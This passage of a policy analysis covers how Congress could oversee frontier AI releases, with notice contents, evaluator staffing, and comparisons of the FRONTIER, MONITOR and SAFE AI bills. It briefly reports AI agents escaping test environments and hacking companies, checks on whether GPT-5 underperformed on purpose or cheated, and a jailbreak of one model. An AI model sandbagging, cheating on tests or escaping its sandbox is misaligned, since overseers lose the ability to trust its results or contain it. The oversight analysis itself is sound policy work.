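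*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) traces the problem to the institute's lack of legal power to compel access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this as one of ten gaps. An American statute could close this gap by making a notice valid only once evaluators have access to the model, so that the waiting period would not start before then.

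Even evaluators who get access to a model depend on its developer for context. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had cut from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

Sometimes the developer doesn't have good evidence to share. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of AI, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. A duty to hand over documents would not have fixed this, so the statute or the agency has to specify some of the tests in advance.

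### From evaluator to executive

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

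Officials who read only the redacted public version would have trouble checking METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures that remain. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted the part a government would probably want most, the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration from continuing, which Mowshowitz (2026) regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

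Redaction can also change the tone of a finding. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the company's central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The two versions are consistent, but the public one is more reassuring. METR read both, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

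Findings can also fail to reach the officials who make the decision. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that the report of a jailbreak in Fable 5 went to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government testers who had already attacked the model's safeguards could have told those officials within an hour or two whether the report described anything new. A statute could require the deciding official to get a written opinion from the evaluators, even just a paragraph, before objecting.

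### From executive to Congress

Officials have the most freedom to withhold information at this last step. On June 26, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House offices about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings. His letter cites the Wall Street Journal (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), so a senator from the president's party was apparently relying on a newspaper to learn what had happened at a testing center that Congress funds. The administration's framework for pre-release review, finished in August, is also secret.

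Some members of Congress have asked the companies for information directly. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies, and also called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). But members of the minority party can't issue subpoenas on their own, so the companies could decide how much to tell them.

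On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee in London, made such a request, asking Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". In a letter with the same title sent that day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity may justify keeping material from the public, but not from a committee that will read it in confidence.

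That argument seems right, and Congress is in a better position than the Commons to act on it, because Anthropic is an American company. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. But a dispute over a subpoena could easily last longer than a 30-day window. Legislators would have the evidence in time only if the statute required the developer to submit it along with the notice.

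### What a usable notice contains

A developer's notice should have six parts:

- **Model access.** Evaluators get the exact version that the developer plans to release, with its safeguards on and off. They can fine-tune it and read the reasoning it writes out before answering.
- **Test results with methods.** Each result comes with the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget behind it, so that evaluators can repeat the test. The developer also lists any tests that it ran but left out of its summary.
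- **Known failures.** These include successful jailbreaks, escapes from test environments and serious incidents. Reports from outsiders count, whether or not the developer agrees with them.
- **Safeguards.** The developer describes what each one blocks, how often it fails and which customers can have it switched off.
- **Deployment plan.** This gives the dates, the groups of users, any plan to publish the weights and the ways in which staff already use the model.
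- **Sworn statement.** A named senior officer swears that the notice is complete and that the developer did not tune the model to do badly on dangerous tasks during testing.

METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 is a precedent for two of these parts. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), using AI to review the model's written reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. But the checklist's exact wording is not public. Sato, a METR staff member, listed it among the redactions and said that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. Sato also said that METR's review was not intended as formal oversight. A statutory notice would be formal oversight, so the questions should be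 public even if some of the answers are not.

Federal law already makes it a crime to lie in a document that the law requires a company to submit to Congress. Omissions are harder to prosecute unless the company had a clear duty to disclose the missing fact, which is a good reason for the statute to list what the document must contain. The penalty for a serious omission could be a fine based on revenue and a new waiting period, which many developers would probably fear more than the fine.

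Facts can also change during the wait. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that developers report material changes in their use of AI for research within four business days. The same deadline would suit corrections to a notice, but a correction in the last week of a 30-day window should extend the wait by a few days.

The table divides this material among three groups. Cleared staff are congressional aides with security clearances who have signed confidentiality agreements.

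| Part of the notice | Public, on release day | Cleared staff, from day 1 | Evaluators, from day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No special access | Demonstrations | Full access to the notified version |
| Test results | Scores, conclusions and outline of methods | Full results and methods | Full results and raw records |
| Known failures | Number and type | Full descriptions, without working attack instructions | Everything needed to reproduce them |
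| Safeguards | General description | Measured failure rates | Design details |
| Deployment plan | Who gets access | Full plan | Full plan |
| Sworn statement | Full text | Full text | Full text |

The public version should also follow METR's practice of disclosing that a company has redacted something and whether a conclusion depends on it. Readers could then at least tell which findings they have to take on trust.

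Developers will object that Congress leaks. Their worry is reasonable, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, and details of a training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor. Cleared staff could read the most sensitive pages in a secure room without taking copies, as they do with some intelligence documents. Staff also don't need to know how the developer trained the model unless that affects its safety.

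### How much time evaluators have had

Outside evaluators have usually had weeks with a new model before release, and have used them mainly to measure capabilities and attack safeguards. Sato recalls that METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025. OpenAI released the model six days later, which left little time to change it in response to the report. In 2026 the US government previewed GPT-5.6 for about a month and then asked for more time.

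Judging a company's claims about risk has taken longer. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report drew on documents, the company's answers and METR's estimate of the length of software tasks the model could complete. The review was published in March 2026, when the model was already on sale. METR published its verdict on the mid-July models on November 5, nearly four months later. A 30-day window that opened on July 15 would have closed in mid-August, two days after METR's team started work at Anthropic.

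That team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny reports that over eleven weeks they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. Studying one question at one company therefore took roughly 138 person-days (2.5 × 11 × 5).

Standing access could shorten later reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Evaluators who already know how a company trains and tests its models don't have to spend the first two weeks of a window learning how it does so. ARI proposes something similar inside government, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. People who spend years inside a company may come to share its views, so the government should rotate them.

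Extra time won't solve every problem, because models' behavior under test is becoming harder to interpret.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

CAISI has a small budget for a body that would have to judge every frontier release. Reported figures for its fiscal 2026 allocation range from $10 million (letter from House members, 2026) to $15 million (Sexton). The figure from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is $11 million. The administration requested $28 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so CAISI might find it harder to get help from the rest of NIST.

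The larger sum has support in both parties. White House science director Michael Kratsios told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, a figure the conservative America First Policy Institute has also proposed. Even with $28 million, CAISI would have less than a tenth of what BIS requested to enforce export controls.

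AISI started with more money. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that grew into the institute. AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), or about one a month since it opened in November 2023. Some tests were probably much deeper than others, but it seems that even a well-funded institute would have to work faster to handle the 33 notices a year in the earlier example.

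### What Congress has of its own

Congress once employed its own technology advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972. The office had about 200 staff at its height and cost around $20 million a year, or more than double that in today's money. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 as part of a drive to cut spending. Its studies were long and often took a year or more, so a revived version would need to work differently to be useful within 30 days.

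The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, has more than 3,000 employees and has had a science and technology team since 2019. It can demand records from federal agencies, which makes it the best existing candidate to check CAISI's work. However, its reports usually take months, and it has no general right to inspect a private developer's models. The Congressional Research Service has about 600 staff and can answer members' questions within days, but it works mostly from documents and doesn't test software.

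Committee staff would read the notices first. A typical committee has a few dozen aides to cover everything in its jurisdiction, and perhaps one or two of them follow AI closely. Those one or two could read 33 short summaries a year, but not 33 sets of test records.

A cheap improvement would be a GAO team of about ten technical specialists with a legal right to see each notice, sit in on CAISI's tests and question the developer. The team would tell committees whether CAISI had asked the right questions and whether its summary matched the results, without repeating the tests. At $350,000 a person, including overhead, it would cost about $3.5 million a year.

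### Counting evaluators against the clock

Suppose developers send 33 notices a year and each model takes 120 evaluator-days to review, slightly less than METR's work at Anthropic took. The reviews would take 3,960 evaluator-days a year, which would require 18 evaluators working 220 days each.

If each employee costs $350,000, CAISI's $11 million budget would pay for about 31 people. If half of them evaluate new American models while the rest do research, write standards and study Chinese models, CAISI would have about 15 evaluators for American models. Under the same assumptions, it would have 40 with a budget of $28 million and about 140 with $100 million.

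| Window | Working days | Evaluators needed to finish one model | Models that 15 evaluators can review at once | Models that 40 can | Models that 140 can |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 10 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 30 days | 21 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 24 |
| 90 days | 64 | 2 | 8 | 21 | 74 |

A longer window helps when several notices arrive together, but it doesn't reduce the total work. Fifteen evaluators can finish about 27 full reviews a year, so six of the 33 models would not get one, whether the window lasted 14 days or 90. With 40 evaluators, CAISI could complete 73 a year, and the length of the window would matter mainly in busy months.

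Legislators also need some of the window for themselves. If CAISI had to send Congress its results by day 15, its evaluators would have about 11 working days. With the present budget, they could review only one model at a time, so if a second notice arrived in the same two weeks, one model would not get a full review.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each review takes 120 evaluator-days. A review that covered hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control in depth might take three times as long. Fifteen evaluators could then finish nine models a year and 40 could finish 24, which is still too few. CAISI could instead spend 20 evaluator-days on each model and fully review only the eight most worrying. This would take only 1,460 evaluator-days a year, or about seven people. Merger agencies save time in the same way, but a quick screen of an AI model can miss a flaw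 like the one Amazon reported in Fable 5.

Hiring more evaluators also can't shorten every test. Evaluators may need a week to fine-tune a model and another to study what it can then do. A 14-day window is therefore realistic only if they have had earlier versions of the model for some weeks. A 90-day window would allow thorough work but delay every harmless model by three months. A 30-day window with early access and at least the $28 million budget looks like the best compromise. Evaluators would do most of their work before the formal notice and use the window to check the final version.

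ARI expects the volume of examinations, not a lack of competence, to limit the government. The arithmetic supports this, as long as CAISI can hire and keep the people it needs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has recruited strong technical staff for less than the private sector pays.

Private evaluators could do some of this work, but developers often pay for it, which gives the evaluators a reason to please them. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models. Congress could avoid this conflict of interest by charging developers a filing fee and letting CAISI choose and pay the evaluators.

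### Whether trusted advisers are enough

Some people will argue that legislators don't need to understand AI models if they have advisers they trust. Members of Congress vote on nuclear agreements and drug laws without being physicists or doctors. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its arrangement with outside evaluators. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and relies on them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

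Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gives the best reason for doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone relies on opaque judgment. A drug reviewer compares trial results with criteria that other experts know and can dispute. But no settled methods exist for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and companies rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could verify or refute. An adviser assessing that risk therefore relies much more on personal judgment than a drug reviewer does.

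Legislators would struggle to judge a model when their advisers disagreed about it. Anthropic and METR both had the private version of the August risk report but disagreed about whether the models might have crossed the early-warning threshold. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A member of Congress who saw only the two conclusions would have little to go on besides the advisers' reputations.

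It also matters who can silence an adviser. The executive can tell CAISI not to publish, and a company can redact a private evaluator's report or decline to renew the evaluator's access. A GAO team would answer to Congress and have access by law. It could still be wrong, or too cautious to give a clear answer, but members could question it in private with the evidence in front of them.

A senator doesn't need to know how to test a model for hacking skills, but someone on the senator's committee staff needs to know enough to ask how many attempts the testers made, whether they removed the safeguards and what result would have changed their minds. Advisers could make this easier by answering the same short list of questions about every model and stating how confident they are in each answer. After a few years, committees could compare those answers with what happened after release and decide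 which advisers to trust.

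## Comparing the current proposals by following one release through them

The three main frontier AI bills in Congress in December 2026 would each let the Commerce Department stop a dangerous model, while OpenAI's competing plan would give nobody that power. Congress would write the rules and then mostly just be informed of how officials applied them. The proposals differ most in what happens if a problem is found late or the evaluators run out of time, so this section follows the same hypothetical release through each one.

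None of the bills is likely to pass in its present form. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their discussion draft only on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will control the next one, as Hashim and colleagues note. Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills and would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

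### What the companies propose

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory for the most capable models but would not let CAISI block a release. CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and could recommend changes. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reproduces the blueprint's text and comments on it clause by clause.

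Congress would set the deadline for each evaluation, and the blueprint doesn't suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, or because of "other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants the requirement to begin only when CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. Congress might therefore have to vote twice, first to build up CAISI and later to make its evaluations compulsory.

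Khan concludes that the evaluation would work more like a well-funded government red team combined with a duty to publish than like a gate. A red team attacks a system to find its flaws. A developer that ignored CAISI's advice would risk bad publicity before the release and liability for severe harm after it. Khan thinks this is workable for most of the framework but weak against catastrophes, because a lawsuit afterwards can't undo one.

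Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to Khan, the government could block a model that failed its tests, or reverse its release. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, which suggests that a model couldn't be released until its tests were finished. But a power to block models that fail could also mean that a release goes ahead unless the government acts. Any bill based on the framework, including the Anthropic draft reported in October, has to specify which rule applies.

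Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Such a body could write common tests and certify models that pass them, which would help with the shortage of agreed methods. It could delay a release only if a law, or important customers such as the government, required its certificate. The executive branch is already moving toward outside checks without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

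### What the bills would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees the same day. The July text has no waiting period, but it would give the secretary of commerce an emergency power over any model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how this would work:

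1. On a preliminary finding, the secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
3. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.
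4. Congress receives a copy of each order, and a report every six months on how the secretary is using the power.

The U.S. House bill sets a high bar for these orders. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to make or release a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. If a model stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies in separate incidents, the $2 billion in total damage might still not qualify.

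The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by Commerce that can see unredacted records at any time. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, calls the July text "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers.

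Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, though the two are still talking. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill relies on private assessors, lets the government block dangerous models and leaves stronger state laws in force. The July version would have displaced laws such as California's SB 53. The revised bill may also set different time limits for emergency orders.

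Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Targeted News Service lists it as part of a major AI safety package. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, and private organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside all AI companies.

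The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of the developer's research. The oversight requirement could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

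Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes the bill's emergency power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would begin almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed the bill on March 1, 2027.

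Several other proposals overlap with these bills:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 to keep advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a program run by the Energy Department, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).
- Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
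- The Senate negotiators who wanted a power to block unsafe models also wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, Stan reported in September.

The departments that would hold these powers all answer to the president, and the July FRONTIER text gives Congress no vote on a release.

### One release, day by day

Suppose a large American developer has built a model called Heron. The developer gives notice on day 0 and plans to start selling access over the internet on day 30. On day 25 a tester finds a way around Heron's safeguards and gets useful help attacking the control systems of power stations. The evaluators need until day 42 to find out whether the attack would work on real equipment. The president wants the release to go ahead.

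Assume that each proposal is law and fully in effect, unless stated otherwise, and that any deadline for evaluators falls on day 30.

Under **OpenAI's blueprint**, CAISI receives Heron on day 0. On day 25 it can recommend a stronger safeguard or a delay, but the developer can refuse. CAISI misses its deadline on day 30, so Heron goes on sale. CAISI delivers its result on day 42, when customers have been using the model for 12 days.

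The duty to publish CAISI's findings may not help much either, because an unfinished evaluation might not have produced any formal findings. A developer that expected a bad result could launch on day 30 and deal with the publicity later. A statute based on the blueprint should therefore require the developer to publish CAISI's interim findings and state which tests are incomplete.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer doesn't have to tell anyone about Heron on day 0, because its public report is due only at launch. The developer's private assessor may already be studying the model. If the assessor decides on day 25 that the danger is imminent, it must refer the case to the commerce secretary by day 28. A provisional order issued on day 29 could keep Heron off the market until day 74.

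But on day 25 the assessor may reasonably think it doesn't know enough to call the danger imminent. It then has no duty to refer the case, and Heron can launch on day 30 even though the assessment is unfinished. If the assessor does refer the case, the secretary may still decline to act against a release the president supports.

Under the **MONITOR Act**, Heron can't launch on day 30 without approval. If the regulator waits for the evaluators and then takes a week to decide, the earliest launch is day 49. A regulator under pressure from the White House might instead approve Heron on day 30. The final text could prevent this by forbidding approval until the required tests are complete.

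Under the **SAFE AI Act draft**, government evaluators start earlier, testing models before the developer's own staff use them, so they might find the flaw weeks before day 0. If they don't, Heron's release probably has to wait until day 42 for the evaluators to confirm that it meets the government's standards. During the first 18 months after the bill becomes law, however, the main protection is an emergency order, and without one Heron launches on day 30.

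**A window modeled on arms sales.** Legislators know about Heron from day 0, but they have only five days to act after the finding. The Senate committee has ten days to consider a resolution before a senator can try to force it out, so a resolution introduced on day 26 could be stuck in committee until day 36. Senators could avoid this by introducing a resolution against every release on day 1. Both chambers would still have to pass it within those five days, and the president would veto it.

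| Rule | Effect of the finding on day 25 | Day 30 | Likely launch | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI recommends a fix | Release allowed | Day 30 | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, no order | None, unless the assessor calls the danger imminent | Release allowed | Day 30 | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July text, order on day 29 | Referral by day 28 | Release barred | Day 74, or earlier if the developer fixes the flaw | Commerce secretary |
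| MONITOR Act | Regulator has a reason to wait | Release barred without approval | Day 49 | Commerce regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft, in full effect | Evaluators inside the company investigate | Release probably barred | Day 42 or later | Commerce secretary |
| SAFE AI Act draft, first 18 months | Secretary may issue an emergency order | Release allowed without an order | Day 30 | Commerce secretary |
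| Arms sales window | Legislators can introduce a resolution | Release allowed | Day 30 | Congress, subject to a veto |

Anthropic's framework would lead to the same result as MONITOR if a model had to pass before release, and the same result as the blueprint if a model could be released unless the government failed it. But under Anthropic's framework, the government could still reverse the release on day 42.

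If the tester found the flaw on day 5 instead, both chambers might pass a resolution by day 20, but the president would still veto it.

Powers that apply after launch matter most when Heron goes on sale on day 30. If the evaluators confirmed a catastrophic risk, the secretary could use the FRONTIER Act to suspend a hosted model on day 42, and the developer could switch it off within hours. The same order would achieve little if the developer had published Heron's weights on day 30.

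### What a delay costs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. If a new model would add 10% to daily revenue, a 30-day delay would cost about $550 million in sales. The formula is daily revenue × the share the new model adds × the days of delay. The 10% is an assumption, so the table also gives a low and a high figure.

| New model adds | Lost sales per day | 30 days | 90 days | Chance of a 90-day block at which a $50 million safeguard pays for itself |
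|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | $3.7 million | $111 million | $333 million | 15% |
| 10% | $18.5 million | $554 million | $1.66 billion | 3% |
| 25% | $46.2 million | $1.39 billion | $4.16 billion | 1.2% |

These figures probably overstate the loss in some ways, because the developer saves the cost of running the model during the delay and some customers will buy later instead of going elsewhere. But a delay can also drive away existing customers. If 1% of Anthropic's current revenue moved to a competitor for a year, the company would lose about $675 million, more than the middle row's estimate for a 30-day delay.

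A wait can cost a developer almost nothing if the developer has planned for it. When the White House cut the access period in its June order from 90 days to 30, David Sacks called the cut "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop. This is plausible if the developer can hand over an almost finished model and spend the 30 days on its own tests and sales preparations. If the model is ready to sell on day 0, the developer loses the full $550 million.

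Legislators gain no bargaining power from a fixed wait, however expensive, because the developer must wait whether or not it cooperates. They need to be able to lengthen or shorten the wait. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator still considering Heron after day 30 can offer the developer a shorter wait, worth $18.5 million a day, whereas a committee chair under a window modeled on arms sales can offer only to drop a resolution.

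The last column of the table shows what that offer is worth. Suppose the chair wants a new safeguard that would cost the developer $50 million. Building it costs less than resisting if the expected loss from a 90-day block exceeds $50 million. If the model adds 10% to revenue, a block would cost the developer $1,663 million, so the chance of a block needs to be only about 3% (50 ÷ 1,663).

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, so a developer may doubt even a 3% chance. A developer sure of the president's support would probably put the chance well below that and refuse the safeguard. If the president were undecided, the developer could easily believe a 3% chance, and the chair might get the safeguard without a vote.

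A request for limited access is harder to win. Suppose the chair wants only named partners to use the model for the first two weeks, and this loses 80% of the new sales. By agreeing, the developer gives up the equivalent of 11.2 days of sales (14 × 0.8) to avoid a possible 90-day block, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a block is above 12%. The size of the company doesn't matter, because revenue scales both losses equally.

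The commerce secretary would have much more to bargain with. A 45-day order under the July FRONTIER text would cost the same developer about $830 million. If the developer expected an even chance of such an order, it could justify spending up to $415 million to avoid one.

The bill's penalties may be too low to support this threat, though. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, less than the $18.5 million a day the model would bring in. The main deterrent would be that willful violations are crimes.

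### When evaluators run out of time

Khan's main objection to OpenAI's deadline is that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. OpenAI's side can fairly reply that a company that has submitted its model on time shouldn't lose sales because Congress gave CAISI too little money. Khan also accepts that the blueprint legitimately aims to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its release.

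Khan's compromise is either to fund CAISI properly or to give it a time-limited extension when it misses a deadline. A single 15-day extension would have been enough for Heron, since the evaluators needed only 12 days. If CAISI could extend the deadline repeatedly, the rule would turn into licensing.

Understaffing seems avoidable given the money involved. At $18.5 million a day, the 12 extra days would cost Heron's developer about $220 million, 20 times CAISI's annual budget of $11 million. Large developers would save money even by paying substantial filing fees if the fees funded faster evaluations.

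The regulator can also fall behind before it sees any models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the July text sets up its new under secretary in one line of the definitions section but gives the office a long list of duties. Three sets of regulations are due within 180 days, including the rules for licensing private assessors. If the licensing rules were late, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor before any existed.

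The danger of such delays depends partly on whether state laws still apply. Khan warns that if Congress overrides those laws before the federal system works, neither will protect the public in the meantime. The three current bills avoid this problem by leaving stronger state laws in place.

### Incumbents and newcomers

A new company may find it harder than Anthropic or OpenAI to pay for evaluations and survive a wait. Khan compares the blueprint's requirements to a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches once its models are powerful enough to count as frontier models. The blueprint says the rules should not create unnecessary barriers for startups, but it doesn't set the threshold or say who pays.

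A 30-day wait can also harm a startup beyond the lost sales. Suppose a company spends $20 million a month and has $120 million in the bank. If it can't sell its first model for 30 days, it uses up a sixth of its cash, and investors may be reluctant to give it more before the launch. Anthropic would lose far more money in the same period, but the delay would barely affect its chances of survival.

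Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its strictest duties apply only to very large developers. Representative Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and spares startups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A 2024 U.S. Senate bill had already stated that new requirements should not shut out new entrants.

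This reply works for the thousands of companies that build products on other firms' models. It is less convincing for a well-funded newcomer about to release its first frontier model, which may be just as dangerous as an established company's. Exempting that model would defeat the purpose of the rule. Testing the model and scaling the filing fee to the company's revenue would be better.

Established developers may also influence the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of AI-driven research progress with frontier developers, who would supply much of the data. Khan worries that whoever defines such a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. But CAISI needs the companies' help because they employ most of the relevant experts. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent researchers check them and leaving the final wording to CAISI.

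### Foreign and open-weight competitors

Industry's main complaint about waiting periods is that foreign competitors don't have to wait. The June executive order, as quoted by CyberScoop, attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". If a comparable foreign model comes out on day 35 and Heron launches on day 49, some customers may switch permanently.

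The bills cover some foreign companies. The July FRONTIER text in the U.S. House applies to any frontier developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so a foreign laboratory that sells access to Americans would probably have the same duties as an American one. Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) expressly counts an open-source release as deployment.

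Enforcement is the hard part. Commerce could fine a foreign company that has American offices or customers, but it would have trouble fining one that only posts its weights abroad. Officials could ask American cloud companies not to host that company's model, which would keep most large businesses from using it.

The competition argument is strongest against delays with no end date. A 30-day wait gives foreign companies little advantage if it overlaps with a developer's own preparations, but a review that might last 50 or 100 days makes it hard to promise customers a release date. American developers therefore have more reason to demand a firm deadline than to oppose a wait altogether.

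OpenAI's blueprint also has a gap for open-weight models. Its incident reports depend on the developer seeing how people use its model, but Khan notes that a developer can't see this after publishing the weights. Those models would therefore get the least oversight after release, which is a reason to examine them more thoroughly beforehand.

### Political misuse

A government that can hold back a model can use that power against a company it dislikes. When each day of delay costs a developer $18.5 million, officials could put heavy pressure on it by asking for one more test. They could also favor a friendly company by approving its model quickly. The MONITOR Act carries the greatest risk of both, because the developer can't release anything until the regulator agrees.

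Supporters of licensing can reply that the executive branch already has much of this power in practice, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June. A statute could at least require officials to publish their standards and give reasons for a refusal. A developer could then ask a court to enforce those duties. Whether the MONITOR Act would be an improvement depends on how firmly its final text imposes them.

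The July FRONTIER text has better protection against a hostile administration. Each order must include an end date, an explanation of its basis, and what the developer has to do to get it lifted. The bill would also make its emergency power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could try to get around this by giving another reason, such as export control.

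The bill does much less about an administration that protects a favored company by failing to act. If the assessor referred Heron on day 28 and the secretary ignored the referral, there would be no order to send to Congress. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive referrals might learn of the danger before federal legislators did.

Congress could fix this by requiring the assessor to send each referral to the secretary and the leaders of the responsible committees at the same time. Those leaders would have two days before Heron's launch to question the developer and ask the secretary to explain the inaction. They couldn't stop the release, but from January the Democratic majority could back up its questions with subpoenas.
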